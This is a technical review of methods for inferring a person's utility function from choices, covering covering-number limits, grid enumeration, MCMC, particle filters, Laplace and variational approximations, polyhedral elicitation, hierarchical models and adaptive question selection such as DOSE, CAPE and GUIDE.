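A learner with no formula would have to list whole functions instead of parameter values. The size of the list depends on the covering number, which is the smallest number of functions needed to put every function in a given set within ε of at least one of them. Let utility run from 0 to 1, and let the distance between two functions be the largest gap between them at any sum of money. If a listed function is within ε of the user's, its expected-utility difference between any two gambles is off by at most 2ε, so it can mispredict an error-free user only when the user's own expected utilities for the two gambles differ by at most 2ε.

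A one-parameter family needs few candidates. If the largest sum is 1, the distance between two power functions with exponents a and b is at most |ln(a/b)|/e. So 26 exponents, spaced by equal ratios, are enough to come within 0.01 of every power function with an exponent between 0.25 and 1. Making the tolerance ε ten times smaller requires about ten times as many exponents.

The set of all increasing, concave functions is far larger. For example, take u(x) = 2x − x² for x between 0 and 1, and divide that range into m equal parts. On each part, either keep the curve or replace it with a straight line between its two ends. This produces 2^m increasing, concave functions, and any two differ by at least 1/(4m²) at some point. If 1/(4m²) is more than 2ε, no candidate can be within ε of two of these functions, so the list must have at least 2^m entries.

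| ε | Enough for power functions with exponents from 0.25 to 1 | Needed for increasing, concave functions with slopes of at most 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26 | at least 8 |
| 0.001 | 255 | at least 2,048 |
| 0.0001 | 2,550 | at least 34 billion |

These lower bounds are loose, especially for an ε of 0.01, but they grow at the right rate. *Covering Numbers for Convex Functions* (Guntuboyina and Sen, 2012) cites a proof that the logarithm of the covering number grows in proportion to ε^(−1/2) if steepness is limited. The result is for convex functions, but it also applies to concave ones, which are convex functions turned upside down. For a family with d parameters, the logarithm usually grows only as d × ln(1/ε). Dropping the formula is therefore like adding parameters as the learner demands more accuracy. For functions of q quantities, such as the amounts of q goods, the rate without a formula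 rises to ε^(−q/2).

Without a limit on steepness, no finite list is enough. Guntuboyina and Sen's counterexample, turned upside down, gives an infinite series of utility functions that each rise in a straight line from 0 to 1 and stay at 1 after a satiation point. If the largest sum is $1,000, the satiation points could be $500, $250, $125 and so on. Any two of these functions differ by at least one half at the lower of their two satiation points. The functions all share a formula with just one parameter, but a learner that knows the formula still needs a lowest plausible satiation point before it can make a list. Guntuboyina and Sen show that the covering number becomes finite again if distance is measured by the average gap between functions instead of the largest gap, but a function that is close on average can still be badly wrong about small sums.

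If the set of candidate functions is too large, the learner can run out of data as well as computing power. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, consider a learner who watches a consumer spend a budget at changing prices. They cite a result by Beigman and Vohra that if the consumer's utility function could be any increasing function, no finite number of purchases guarantees useful predictions for every possible pattern of prices and budgets. Also assuming concavity doesn't help, because any finite set of purchases that fits some increasing utility function also fits a concave one. But if utility is a weighted sum of the quantities of n goods, a number of purchases roughly proportional to n² is enough. The error bound of Chambers and colleagues is consistent with these results, because it concerns choices between two options and is informative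 only if V, their measure of a family's flexibility, is finite.

The extreme case is a prior over every utility function that a computer program can calculate. There are infinitely many, but a prior can cover them all if the probabilities shrink fast enough. One scheme in the tutorial on minimum description length is equivalent to giving the kth candidate a probability of 1/(2k²). With enough data, the learner then predicts almost as well as the best of the first k candidates, though a larger k needs more data.

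No learner could do this by listing every candidate. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, a length equal to only about a dozen characters of text. The learner couldn't even write out the list of valid candidates, because no general procedure can determine which programs give a utility for every outcome and which run forever on some of them. Practical systems with open-ended candidates consider only a few at a time. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025), for instance, has a language model propose candidates and discard those that conflict with the user's answers.

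### Where a full list is still the best method

Enumeration remains a good choice for one to three parameters. *Bayesian Computation in Astronomy* (2023) calls grids unusable above three, but the limit depends on how long each likelihood takes to calculate. A computer can calculate the probability of a choice between two gambles in a tiny fraction of a second, so listing every combination of four parameters with 20 values each is feasible. A test of language models as flight-booking assistants involves only 624 candidates. If each likelihood required a one-minute simulation, even 400 candidates would take almost seven hours.

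Enumeration gives the exact posterior when the true parameters can take only the listed values. If they vary continuously, it gives what *Fast Gibbs sampling for the local and global trend Bayesian exponential smoothing* (2024) calls a "quantised approximation", which is often adequate if there are enough candidates or if predictions hardly depend on the exact parameter values. Enumeration can't fail to converge, whereas maximum likelihood did fail for some of the subjects studied by Gao and colleagues. The coating study judges faster methods against its refined grid, which it treats as the true posterior.

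A full list is also useful when the posterior has several peaks. Under the logit rule, for example, an r of 1.13 and an r of 2 can fit the same answers equally well. A method that starts from one guess and keeps improving it will find only one of these values, but a sufficiently fine grid contains both.

Stahl found several peaks in the distribution of parameters across the 80 subjects. The most prominent was at an r of 0.85 with a distortion parameter of 0.68, where 1 means no distortion. The next was at an r of 0.45 with no distortion, and the third was at an r of 0.85 with a distortion parameter of 1.47. Because the first peak is well below 1 and the third well above it, the average distortion parameter of 1.01 doesn't show that people take probabilities at face value. Both of those peaks are also at the upper limit of the range for choice precision, so a wider grid might have put them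 somewhere else. Stahl reports, however, that the results are robust to the choice of prior for precision.

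## What can replace the full list of candidates?

After a few choices, most candidates on a long list are very improbable, but the learner still has to update all of them. The learner can avoid this by sampling only probable candidates or by approximating the posterior with a simple formula. If the user never errs, the learner can store the boundaries of the region of parameter values that are still possible.

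### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) produces a sample in which each region of parameter values appears in proportion to its posterior probability. Its simplest version has five steps:

1. Start from any candidate θ that the prior allows.
2. Propose a nearby candidate θ′ by adding a small random amount to each parameter.
3. For each of the two, multiply the prior by the likelihood of all the choices so far. Divide the result for θ′ by the result for θ.
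4. If this ratio is at least 1, move to θ′. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio.
5. Record the current candidate and return to step 2.

The user accepted a sure $30 instead of the ticket and then refused a sure $20, with errors on a scale of $10. The probability of these answers is 0.39 if the exponent is 0.5, and 0.24 if it is 0.75. If the prior is flat, a chain at 0.5 accepts a proposed move to 0.75 with probability 0.62, and it always accepts the reverse move. The chain therefore spends 0.62 times as long near 0.75 as near 0.5 in the long run, which matches the ratio of their posterior probabilities. The sum over all candidates in Bayes' rule cancels out of this ratio, so the learner never has to calculate it.

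A sample also makes it easy to work out anything that depends on the parameters. In *Application*, Bland fits r and the choice precision separately for each of 175 students who made 100 choices, then computes the certainty equivalent of a gamble for each sampled pair of values. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the dollar value is.

Each step of the chain computes the likelihood of all n choices under one new candidate. The chain usually needs more steps when there are more parameters, but the number need not grow exponentially. Gao and colleagues estimated 452 parameters together with a chain of 12,500 steps, of which they discarded the first 2,500. A grid with only two values for each parameter would have about 10¹³⁶ candidates.

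MCMC can fail when the posterior has two peaks. Suppose a user with a known precision of 100 chooses a hundred times between a sure $30 and an even chance of $10 or $100, and gambles ten times. Values of about 1.13 and 2 for r fit these answers equally well. An r of 1.38, between the two, makes the answers less than a billionth as probable, so a chain that takes small steps will almost never cross from one peak to the other. Gao and colleagues checked their chains by plotting them, measuring how strongly nearby steps were correlated, and comparing the first half of the sample with the second. A chain stuck on one peak could pass all three checks, so it is safer to run several chains from widely separated starting points.

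### Particle filters

MCMC normally has to run again after each new choice. A particle filter instead keeps a fixed number of candidates, called particles, and updates them as choices arrive. Chopin (2004), in *Central limit theorem for sequential Monte Carlo methods*, sets out the general procedure, which for a user's choices becomes:

1. Draw H particles from the prior and give them equal weights.
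2. After each choice, multiply each particle's weight by the probability of that choice under its parameters.
3. Draw H new particles from the old ones, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and make the weights equal again. This is called resampling.

Resampling removes improbable particles and copies probable ones. The learner calculates only H likelihoods per choice, one for each particle. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) uses a particle filter because the integral in Bayes' rule is difficult to calculate directly.

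In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) compared a particle filter with a full grid. They simulated people dividing money between themselves and someone else, using utility functions with one to nine unknown parameters and nine grid values for each parameter. After 20 choices, the posteriors from the two methods had a correlation above 0.993 in every case, and the filter was typically orders of magnitude faster. However, the number of particles was set as a percentage of the grid's size, from 5% to 95%. With nine parameters, even 5% is about 19 million particles, so the test doesn't show that a small number would be enough.

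Particle filters were designed mainly for quantities that change over time, such as the position of a moving object. The changes spread the particles out again after each resampling. A user's exponent stays the same, so resampling can only copy values that were in the original draw. The number of distinct values can then only fall, often to a handful or even one, as Fearnhead and Künsch point out in *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (2017). *Parameter Learning and Change Detection Using a Particle Filter With Accelerated Adaptation* (2018) gives an example in which only four distinct values remained.

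Suppose the learner draws 1,000 values for the ticket, spread evenly from $0 to $50. After 100 well-chosen questions, the posterior standard deviation is about $2, so most of the probability lies in a range about $8 wide. Only about 160 of the original values are in that range. With eight parameters, each known equally well, the corresponding region would hold about four ten-millionths of the prior, and a million particles would probably include none there. Chopin proves that, with p fixed parameters and t observations, the variance of the filter's error grows in proportion to t^(p/2). To keep the error constant, the number of particles must grow at that rate, as must the number of points in a grid.

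The learner therefore needs a way to create new values. The simplest is to add a little random noise to every particle after resampling, but noise alone would make the posterior look wider than it is. If the noise's variance were 1% of the posterior variance each time, 100 rounds would multiply the variance by 2.7, ignoring the effect of the choices. Liu and West prevent this by first moving each particle slightly towards the average, and Fearnhead and Künsch consider this version the most effective. It works badly when the posterior has two peaks, because the average may lie in the gap between them.

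*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) draws new particles from a normal distribution fitted to the old ones. This keeps the particles varied but discards any skew or second peak in the old particles' distribution.

Applying a few MCMC steps to each particle is more accurate. These steps use the true posterior, so they add new values without distorting it. However, the learner has to store all the earlier choices and process them again. Chopin suggests that refreshing at exponentially spaced times may be enough, for example after 8, 16, 32 and 64 choices. According to *An Adaptive Resample-Move Algorithm for Estimating Normalizing Constants* (2016), the refreshing steps help only if the posterior changes gradually. After one very surprising answer, few particles may be left in the probable region, and a few steps may not move the others there.

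### Approximation around the best fit

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution. The learner finds the most probable parameter values, which become the mean, and then uses the curvature of the log posterior at that point to set the variances and correlations (*To MCMC or not to MCMC*, 2025). The sharper the peak, the smaller the variance. With eight parameters, the normal distribution is described by 44 numbers, while a grid with 20 values per parameter needs 25.6 billion probabilities. The whole calculation takes only slightly more work than finding the most probable values, according to *Laplace's Method Approximations for Probabilistic Inference in Belief Networks with Continuous Variables* (2013).

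With few choices, the posterior for an exponent is often too skewed for the Laplace approximation to be accurate. For the user who accepted $30 and refused $20, with a flat prior on exponents between 0 and 2, the approximation has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.21. It gives exponents above 1 a probability of less than 1%, while the true posterior gives them 16%, so the learner would be far too confident that the user is risk-averse. It also gives almost 1% to negative exponents, which the prior excludes. Using the logarithm of the exponent as the parameter removes the negative values and raises the probability of an exponent above 1 to about 10%, which is still too low.

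The skew usually fades as the user makes more choices. In *Bayesian inference of flame impulse responses* (2026), an engineering study, the Laplace approximation missed the skew with 5% of the recorded signal but closely matched MCMC with 10% or 20%. Correcting the approximation for skew can also help. In *Laplace and skew-Laplace approximations for Dirichlet process mixture posterior density* (2026), the corrected version typically had about 30% less error in complicated cases and was still much faster than MCMC.

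More data doesn't help when two values fit equally well. For the user who gambled ten times out of a hundred, the peaks at r = 1.13 and r = 2 have the same height, but the second is about seven times as wide, so under a flat prior it holds almost nine tenths of the probability. A learner that starts its search near 1 will find the first peak and report an r of 1.13 with a standard deviation of about 0.01. That estimate looks precise but leaves out most of the posterior.

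Variational inference also uses a simple distribution, often a normal one, but fits it to the posterior as a whole. It chooses the distribution q that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the posterior,

∫ q(θ) ln[q(θ) / P(θ | c)] dθ.

*Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) reports that this typically gives more accurate variances and correlations than the Laplace approximation, which depends only on the curvature at one point. In the two-peak example, the divergence is about 0.13 for a normal distribution on the wide peak and 2.1 for one on the narrow peak, so the best fit is on the wide peak, near r = 2, and misses the narrow one. A normal distribution that covered both peaks would have a much larger divergence, because it would put much of its probability in the gap between them, where the posterior is almost zero.

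Both methods can handle inconsistent answers if the likelihood allows for errors. *Preference Construction* (2025), for example, uses variational inference on pairwise comparisons so that one mistaken answer cannot exclude the user's true preferences. The Laplace approximation requires a smooth posterior, which is a problem when estimating a satiation point b, because min(x, b) has a kink where b equals the payoff x.

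### Cutting a polyhedron

If utility is a weighted sum and the user never errs, the learner can describe everything it knows without any probabilities. Suppose the user prefers option A to option B, with attribute levels x^A and x^B. The weights must then satisfy

w₁(x₁^A − x₁^B) + … + wₙ(xₙ^A − xₙ^B) ≥ 0.

This inequality has a flat boundary, so each choice cuts the set of possible weights along a plane. The remaining weights form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, and the learner only has to store one inequality per choice.

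Linear programming can answer many questions about the user by finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum subject to such inequalities. In the earlier example with three attributes of a flat, two choices showed that the weight on size was more than twice the weight on commute, and that the weight on quietness was more than half the weight on size. If a new flat scores 0.1 more than another on size and 0.2 more on quietness, but 0.2 less on commute, its utility must be at least 0.05 higher. This minimum occurs when the weights on size, commute and quietness are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The learner can therefore be sure that the user prefers the new flat, even though the weight on quietness could be anything from 0.25 to 1. The learner can also test whether an option could be the user's favourite by checking whether any remaining weights make it at least as good as every other option.

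The polyhedral method uses the shape of the region to choose questions. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (Wei, Liu and Xu, 2026) describes the standard version, by Toubia and colleagues. This version finds a central point of the polyhedron, encloses the polyhedron in an ellipsoid, and looks for two options whose dividing plane passes through that point and cuts across the ellipsoid's longest axis. The method works well in practice, but nobody has proved that the region always shrinks to a single point. Successive cuts can be nearly parallel, which makes the region thinner but not much shorter.

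Wei and colleagues guarantee convergence by asking questions in rounds. For N weights that add up to 1, each round has N − 1 questions whose dividing planes are perpendicular to each other and pass through the centre of the smallest ball containing the region. Every round multiplies the radius of that ball by at most √(1 − 1/(N − 1)). Reducing the radius to a hundredth of its original length takes at most 28 questions with three weights and 420 with eight. This maximum grows roughly with the square of the number of weights, far more slowly than the size of a grid, but few users would answer 420 questions.

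If a method treats every answer as certain, one wrong answer can permanently rule out the true weights. In *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024) simulated users who chose among 1,000 options and answered 10% of questions wrongly. A method that treated answers as certain found the best option for 60% of users when there were three attributes and 28% when there were six. A Bayesian method with 50,000 particles found it for 97–100%.

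Sampling 4,000 sets of weights and counting how many of the user's answers each set contradicted gave the same range of success rates. This method keeps every set that contradicts at most two more answers than the best set does, and stops when all the sets it has kept favour the same option. It took about 0.04 seconds per question, compared with 2.6 to 5.5 seconds for the Bayesian method. But the sample is still a list of candidates, and it covers the possible weights more sparsely as attributes are added. For six attributes, 4,000 sets are equivalent to a grid with only about five values for each of the five free weights.

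### A short grid for the exponent

An unknown exponent makes the boundaries curved. Suppose two attributes each run from 0 to 1, and the user's utility is w x₁^a + (1 − w) x₂^a. If the user prefers an option that scores 0.5 on both attributes to one that scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, w must be below 0.5^a. A weight of 0.8 with an exponent of 0.25 satisfies this condition, and so does a weight of 0.2 with an exponent of 2. Their midpoint, a weight of 0.5 with an exponent of 1.125, doesn't. A region defined by linear inequalities always contains the midpoint of any two of its points, so this region isn't a polyhedron and linear programming no longer applies.

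The full list can be replaced by approximating the utility curve with straight segments. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) treats the rise in utility over each segment as a separate unknown, so expected utility is a weighted sum of these rises. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) uses the same idea for distorted probabilities. But this approach discards the known formula, replacing a single unknown exponent with one unknown per segment.

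A learner that knows the formula can instead list a few exponents and use geometry for the weights:

1. Choose a short list of exponents.
2. For each one, raise all the attribute levels to that exponent. Utility is now a weighted sum of known numbers.
3. Keep a separate polyhedron of possible weights for each exponent, and cut all of them after each choice.
4. Drop an exponent if its polyhedron becomes empty.

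Suppose the user in the example also prefers an option that scores 0.6 on both attributes to one that scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second. Then w must be above 1 − 0.6^a.

| Exponent | First choice | Second choice | Weights left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | w below 0.71 | w above 0.23 | 0.23 to 0.71 |
| 1 | w below 0.50 | w above 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.50 |
| 2 | w below 0.25 | w above 0.64 | none |

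The two choices rule out an exponent of 2. If all weights and the two remaining exponents were equally probable at the start, an exponent of 0.5 has a posterior probability of about 83%, calculated from the lengths of the remaining intervals. With 20 exponents and eight weights, the learner maintains 20 polyhedra, while a full grid with 20 values for each of the seven free weights and the exponent has 25.6 billion candidates.

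If the user makes errors, the learner can replace each polyhedron with a posterior over the weights. Under the logit rule, the learner can work with the products vᵢ = βwᵢ, whose sum is the choice precision, so it doesn't need a separate grid for precision. With a flat or normal prior on these products, the posterior for each fixed exponent has only one peak, because the logarithm of a logit probability is a concave function of a weighted sum. MCMC then has no second peak to miss, and the Laplace approximation is more reliable. To compare exponents, the learner needs the average likelihood of the choices over the prior for v, which the Laplace approximation estimates as

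P(c | a) ≈ P(c | v̂, a) P(v̂) (2π)^(m/2) / √det H,

where v̂ is the most probable set of products, m is their number and H is the matrix of curvatures at that point. The last factor measures the width of the peak, which matters as much as its height.

Combining methods in this way also has theoretical support. Chopin proves that if a particle filter samples only some of the unknowns and handles the rest exactly, the variance of its error is never larger than when it samples all of them.

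Stanley and colleagues give a utility function that would suit this scheme. It weights a person's own payoff, the other person's payoff, being behind, and being ahead, and all four terms share one exponent. The advantage disappears if every attribute has its own exponent, because the learner then needs a grid over all the exponents.

### Pooling choices across people

A hierarchical model makes up for a lack of choices from one user, because each person's prior comes from everyone's choices. The other methods only make that user's posterior easier to calculate. After their 80 choices between lotteries, the 111 people studied by Gao and colleagues chose 24 times whether to buy insurance that fully covered a possible loss. The premium and the size of the loss varied between questions.

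Each person had four parameters: r, two for distorted probabilities, and one for noise. Another eight described the mean and variance of each parameter in the population, for a total of 452. The hierarchical model produced estimates for the 31 people for whom maximum likelihood had failed. For most of them, the estimates were not close to the population average, so the model was not simply repeating that average, and their choices did contain information. For three other people, maximum likelihood gave an r between 3 and 4.5, while the hierarchical estimates were between 0.1 and 0.4.

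The researchers used the lottery choices to judge the insurance decisions. For each decision, they calculated the difference between the certainty equivalents of buying and not buying, and counted it as a gain if the person had chosen the better option and a loss otherwise. A person's efficiency was their net gain as a share of what they would have gained by always choosing the better option.

To find out how many lottery choices they needed, they repeated the analysis with a random subset of each person's answers. The table shows how closely the results matched those from all 80 answers.

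| Lottery choices per person | Correlation for efficiency |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.79 |
| 40 | 0.90 |
| 60 | 0.97 |

Different people kept different questions, so the group still covered all 80. This helped the model estimate the population distribution well even when each person answered only 20. The correlations compare estimates from short interviews with estimates from longer ones that include the same answers, so they don't measure how close either comes to people's true preferences. Some parameters needed more data than others. With 40 choices, the correlation for one of the two distortion parameters was only 0.68.

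Gao and colleagues also estimated that withdrawing the insurance after 12 decisions from everyone it had made worse off would have raised the group's total welfare by 108%. This figure depends on the estimated preferences being right, since those estimates determine who was worse off and by how much.

The learner can keep the population distribution as a prior and update it for each new user with whichever method suits the utility formula, without analyzing everyone's choices again.

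### Comparing the methods

| Method | Number of parameters | Tolerates errors | Type of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | up to about four | yes | exact for the listed values |
| MCMC | hundreds | yes | sampled |
| Particle filter | a few, or more with refreshing | yes | sampled |
| Laplace or variational | many, if there is one main peak | yes | approximate formula |
| Polyhedron | many weights, no unknown exponent | no | a set |
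| Exponent grid with polyhedra | many weights, one or two exponents | no | a set for each exponent |
| Exponent grid with sampling | many weights, one or two exponents | yes | sampled for each exponent |
| Hierarchical model with MCMC | a few per person, hundreds in total | yes | sampled |

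## Which questions reveal the parameters fastest?

Faster ways of calculating the posterior save computing time, but the length of the interview depends on the questions. Suppose a fixed questionnaire offers the ticket with a 50% chance of $100 against sure sums of $5, $15, $25 and so on up to $95. A user who values the ticket at $25, and errs on a scale of $10, takes each of the five largest sums with a probability above 95%, so half of the questionnaire is almost wasted on this user. For another user who values the ticket at $70, the questions about small sums are redundant, so no single shorter list suits both.

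### Expected information gain

The expected information gain of a question is how much the learner expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the parameters. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ P(θ) log₂ P(θ), in bits. Four equally probable candidates have an entropy of 2 bits, and an answer that ruled out two of them would reduce it to 1 bit.

The learner could work out the posterior after each possible answer and average the reductions. An equivalent formula is easier to use:

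gain = H(answer) − Σ P(θ) H(answer | θ).

The first term is the entropy of the answer under the learner's current beliefs about θ. The second is the average entropy that would remain if the learner knew θ, and this remaining entropy comes only from the user's errors.

We can compare offering a sure $30 with offering a sure $60, using the earlier exponents of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with equal priors and an error scale of $10.

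| | Sure $30 | Sure $60 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of taking it, exponent 0.25 | 91% | 99.5% |
| Exponent 0.5 | 62% | 97% |
| Exponent 0.75 | 28% | 88% |
| Exponent 1 | 12% | 73% |
| Average chance | 48% | 90% |
| Entropy of the answer | 1.00 bits | 0.48 bits |
| Average entropy if the exponent were known | 0.69 bits | 0.40 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0.31 bits | 0.09 bits |

The $30 question yields more than three times as much information about the exponent as the $60 one. But an unpredictable answer isn't enough to make a question informative. A choice between two identical tickets would be a coin toss under every exponent, so the user's answer would yield no information. A good question makes different exponents predict different answers, each with some confidence.

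The best next question depends on the last answer. If the user takes the $30, offering $20 next has an expected gain of 0.25 bits, compared with 0.19 for $40. If the user refuses the $30, $40 is the better offer, with an expected gain of 0.16 bits, compared with 0.14 for $20.

### The adaptive loop and its cost

A learner that adapts its questions repeats the same few steps:

1. Start with a prior over the candidates.
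2. For every possible question, calculate the probability of each answer under each candidate, and from these the expected information gain.
3. Ask the question with the largest gain.
4. Update the candidates' probabilities with Bayes' rule.
5. Stop after a fixed number of questions, or when the posterior is narrow enough. Otherwise, return to step 2.

With M possible questions, A possible answers and K candidates, step 2 takes about M × A × K calculations. For 3,648 questions, two answers and 960 candidates, that is about 7 million calculations, or less than a tenth of a second at 100 million per second. But K grows exponentially with the number of parameters if the candidates form a grid.

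Planning two questions ahead takes far more computation, because the learner has to consider every possible second question after every answer to every first question. This requires (M × A)² × K calculations, which take more than eight minutes in this example. Planning three questions ahead would take 43 days. Most methods are therefore greedy, meaning that they choose each question as if it were the last.

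### DOSE

Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation, or DOSE, uses this loop to measure attitudes to risk and loss. Chapman and colleagues used it in their survey of 2,000 American adults. They assumed that a gain of x has utility x^ρ and a loss of x has utility −λx^ρ, where λ is the weight on losses. A third parameter, μ, is the choice precision in a logit rule. The prior was flat over a limited range of each parameter, with μ between 0 and 8.

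Each question offered a choice between a sure amount and an even chance of two outcomes. Some questions involved only gains, while in others the person could accept or reject an even chance of winning G or losing L. Apart from errors, a person accepts such a gamble if λ is below (G/L)^ρ. Someone who is indifferent to an even chance of winning $10 or losing $5 has a λ of 1.74 if ρ is 0.8, but only 1.32 if ρ is 0.4. The learner can infer little about λ from the answer until it has some idea of ρ, so the first four questions involved only gains.

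DOSE picks the question with the largest expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's beliefs before and after the answer:

Σₖ Σₐ pₖ lₖ(a) log[lₖ(a) / Σⱼ pⱼ lⱼ(a)].

Here pₖ is the current probability of candidate k, and lₖ(a) is the probability of answer a under that candidate. With base-2 logarithms, this equals the expected information gain in bits.

The survey platform could not run these calculations live, so Chapman and colleagues worked out in advance which question should follow each possible series of answers. To make this feasible, they used a coarse grid of 12 values for ρ, 20 for λ and 4 for μ, and a slightly different version of the criterion. They also treated the parameters as independent after each answer, although the meaning of an answer about losses depends on ρ. Afterwards they re-estimated everyone's parameters on a finer grid, so the coarse grid affected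 only which questions people saw.

Before the survey, Chapman and colleagues tested DOSE on data from two earlier experiments, in which 120 students had each answered the same 140 questions. DOSE chose the order of the questions for each student and received the recorded answer to each one it picked. After 20 questions, its estimates differed from those based on all 140 answers by about 12% on average, compared with 21–22% when the order was random. With random ordering, it took about 45 questions for loss aversion and 55 for risk aversion to match DOSE's accuracy after 20. Giving DOSE a prior fitted to these same students hardly improved its choice of questions.

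The students' true parameters were unknown, so Chapman and colleagues also simulated 10,000 users with known parameters. They compared DOSE with price lists, in which a user repeatedly chooses between a fixed gamble and a rising sure sum, and with a menu, in which the user picks one of six gambles.

| Method | Average error, loss aversion | Rank correlation with truth | Average error, risk aversion | Rank correlation with truth |
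|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOSE, 10 questions | 21% | 0.86 | 21% | 0.66 |
| DOSE, 20 questions | 15% | 0.91 | 15% | 0.79 |
| Price lists | 36% | 0.65 | 37% | 0.45 |
| Menu of six gambles | – | – | 35% | 0.28 |

This comparison favours DOSE, because the simulated users followed exactly the utility function and error rule that DOSE assumes. The price lists also gave no estimate of loss aversion for 11% of the simulated users, whose answers to the two lists contradicted each other.

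The survey tested the method by asking people ten questions about risk and ten about delayed payments, with real money at stake. About six months later, 1,465 of them answered again. Estimates from the two rounds had correlations of 0.45 for risk aversion, 0.40 for loss aversion and 0.47 for the discount factor. Price lists in the same survey had lower correlations, at 0.26 and 0.29 for risk and 0.20 and 0.28 for time. The ten risk questions took a median of 115 seconds, while the instructions and first price list took 259.

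A stable measure can still be a bad one if people always click the same button, but fewer than 6% chose the same option in all ten risk questions. The estimates also correlated with other traits, which pure noise would not. Risk aversion had a correlation of −0.21 with cognitive ability using DOSE and −0.04 using price lists. Among people whose choices were more consistent than the median, price lists gave a correlation similar to the one from DOSE, which suggests that errors had hidden the relationship in the full sample.

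Choice precision was the least stable parameter, with a correlation of only 0.22 between rounds. DOSE never repeated a question to the same person, although repeating questions is a direct way to measure error. *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) again reports that DOSE was about twice as accurate as established methods in simulations.

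### Adding information about the population

In *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*, Toubia, Johnson and colleagues (2013) choose questions without a grid of candidate parameter values. Their model of risky choice has an exponent, a weight on losses and a parameter for distorted probabilities, all of which can vary continuously. After each answer, they find the most probable parameter values and the curvature of the posterior there, as in the Laplace approximation. They then ask the question that maximises the expected determinant of the matrix of curvatures. A larger determinant means a sharper peak, and so a smaller region of plausible values. The computation per question no longer depends on the number of candidates, but the method considers only one peak of the posterior.

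Toubia and colleagues also use a hierarchical model, whose population distribution can guide both the choice of questions and the final estimates. In their experiment, it mainly affected the estimates. It must have had little effect on the questions, because the prior used to choose them had a variance of 100 for every parameter, which is almost flat over the plausible range.

The experiment compared the adaptive method with price lists. For risk, 253 online participants first stated how much they would pay for eight gambles. Half then answered 16 adaptive questions, and the others completed three lists with 35 rows in total. The adaptive method predicted the stated prices significantly better and took about the same time. Better questions may not fully explain this, since the lists were designed so that the parameters could be read directly from the rows where people switched, without using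 information about the population.

The test with delayed payments separates the two effects better, because Toubia and colleagues used the same hierarchical model for both groups. In this test, 20 adaptive questions predicted people's other choices as well as 75 fixed ones did, and took significantly less time.

### Telling families apart

A learner may also be unsure which family of utility functions is right. If a user values a 50% chance of $100 at about $38, power and exponential utility fit equally well, and more questions about the same gamble would refine both parameters without showing which family is right. A choice between a sure $200 and a 50% chance of $1,000 would show this, because only a user with power utility would gamble.

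*Bayesian Rapid Optimal Adaptive Design (BROAD)*, by Ray, Golovin and colleagues, uses a criterion called EC2 to choose questions that distinguish between six theories of risky choice. EC2 gives each theory a group containing the noisy patterns of answers it could produce. Each pair of possibilities from different groups has a weight equal to the product of their probabilities, and the learner picks the question expected to eliminate the most weight. Pairs within a group have no weight. If all power functions form one group, a question that can only distinguish an exponent of 0.7 from one of 0.8 therefore has no value under EC2, even if its expected information gain about the exponent is large.

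Chapman and colleagues think the Kullback–Leibler criterion suits parameter estimation but may be less efficient for choosing between models. *Optimal Decision Stimuli for Risky Choice Experiments* also adapts each question to the previous answers in order to distinguish between models. By Chapman and colleagues' count, other studies in this line of work used 80 or 101 questions per person, which would be too many for most surveys.

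### Questions for AI assistants

Two systems from 2026 use information gain to find out what a person wants from an AI assistant. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, which learns how a user would like a problem explained. For each problem, CAPE considers 15 criteria, such as humour or formal definitions, and can ask about five. There are 360,360 possible sequences of five questions, so CAPE chooses them one at a time.

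CAPE first learns from other users' complete profiles how preferences correlate. It describes each new user with a short list of numbers, z, so an answer about one criterion changes the predictions for all the others. For example, a user who dislikes a conversational tone probably wants formal definitions. One version of CAPE asks about the criterion whose answer has the largest expected information gain about z.

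Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on simulated users in four subject areas. A score of 0 meant the final response suited the user no better than a generic one, and 100 meant it was as good as a response based on the user's full profile. CAPE scored 77–87, while an 8-billion-parameter language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask its own questions scored 55–76. CAPE also adapted more to users' answers. When two users answered differently, its next question differed 39–62% of the time, compared with 0–28% for the trained model.

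A baseline that assumed average preferences for every user scored 72–82 without asking any questions, so five questions added only four to six points in each subject area. Choosing the questions by their expected value instead of at random saved about one question per user. Most of CAPE's advantage comes from data about other people, and only a little from the order of its questions.

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends investments. It models a user's utility as a weighted sum of scores on dimensions such as risk tolerance, and uses 200 particles to represent its uncertainty about the weights. The system can ask a user to compare two portfolios, to say which of two dimensions matters more, or to confirm a rule. It scores each question by how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the ranking of the portfolios, so a question scores low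 if it would refine a weight without affecting the ranking.

Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE with five simulated investors and 75 portfolios against two earlier systems: OPEN, which chooses comparisons by information gain, and PEBOL. They measured regret, the difference in utility between the best portfolio and the recommended one. After one question, average regret was 0.278 for GUIDE, 0.678 for OPEN and 0.651 for PEBOL. After five questions, GUIDE's regret had fallen to 0.038, over 90% lower than OPEN's or PEBOL's.

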